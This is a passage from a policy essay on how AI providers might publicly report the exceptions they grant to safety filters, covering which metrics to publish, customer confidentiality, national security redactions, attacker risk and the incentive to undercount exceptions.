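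The median age of open exceptions shows whether exceptions end. If a provider grants six exceptions each quarter and closes 5% of those open, the median will eventually reach about 3.4 years. If it closes 25%, the median will settle at about seven months. Outsiders could tell these cases apart without seeing any files. A sudden burst of approvals also lowers the median, so the report should give the age of the oldest exception too.

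The last two rows belong together. If the provider published only the zero, it would get credit for not looking.

A short list of reasons for refusals would help applicants. Trellis, the start-up that Microsoft turned down for lacking an account team, could have used such a list to see whether any company like it had ever been approved.

### Confidentiality, security and attackers

Customers and providers both have good reasons to keep exceptions private. A law firm may not want its opponents to know how it handles files, and a provider may not want its rivals to know who its clients are. Publishing only totals mostly avoids this problem, but a total for a small group can still reveal which customers have exceptions. If a provider reported that all ten of its ten largest customers had one, anyone who could guess the client list would know about each of them. Reporting "22 of the 100 largest"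 would not show for certain that any particular customer had one.

Changes in the published figures can also identify a customer. If a bank announces a contract in May and the number of high-severity exceptions rises from three to four that quarter, reporters will conclude that the new exception is the bank's. To prevent this, the provider could publish the figures six months late, round the share of requests to the nearest 5%, and avoid tables that combine severity with industry. Regulators should get the exact figures immediately, because a delay would slow their response to a growing risk.

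National security is a stronger objection for some government customers. Even disclosing that an exception exists could reveal that an intelligence agency is using a model for a particular purpose. In most cases the provider can include government exceptions in its totals without naming the agency. If that would still reveal too much, it can leave them out and say so. Similarly, SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires when national security is at stake, but they must describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the original for five years.

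Somebody outside the company still needs to see what the provider leaves out. Otherwise, the exceptions that allow the most dangerous uses could get the least scrutiny. An official with a security clearance could review these exceptions, provided the official doesn't work for the agency that asked for them.

Attackers would gain little from most of the published figures. They already know that some customers have relaxed filters, because providers advertise programmes that offer them. They still need the name of a poorly protected customer, or of the company that handles logins for several exempt customers, so the provider should keep both out of the report. It should also repair a failed control before publishing details of the failure.

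The full register is much more valuable to a thief, and every copy is another target. Auditors and regulators could therefore read it on the provider's premises instead of taking a copy. If states need to exchange confidential reports, they may be able to use an existing platform for financial regulation, as Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*.

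Companies may also worry that publishing figures gives people something to sue over. A provider that reports 40 exceptions and later finds seven more has made a false statement, a risk it could have avoided by publishing nothing. The good-faith protection in the state laws would help a provider that searched properly, at least for statements those laws cover. Regulators could also require the same figures from every large developer, so that the more open companies wouldn't be the only ones at risk of being sued.

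Publishing exception counts creates a harder problem, because it rewards companies for finding fewer exceptions. An AI provider may be reluctant to publish numbers that make it look bad, as Meta was when the Oversight Board asked for them. If it has to publish them, it can lower the count by searching less thoroughly for unrecorded exceptions. Its published report should therefore state how many accounts it checked and which settings it compared, so that an outside auditor can repeat the search on a random sample of accounts.
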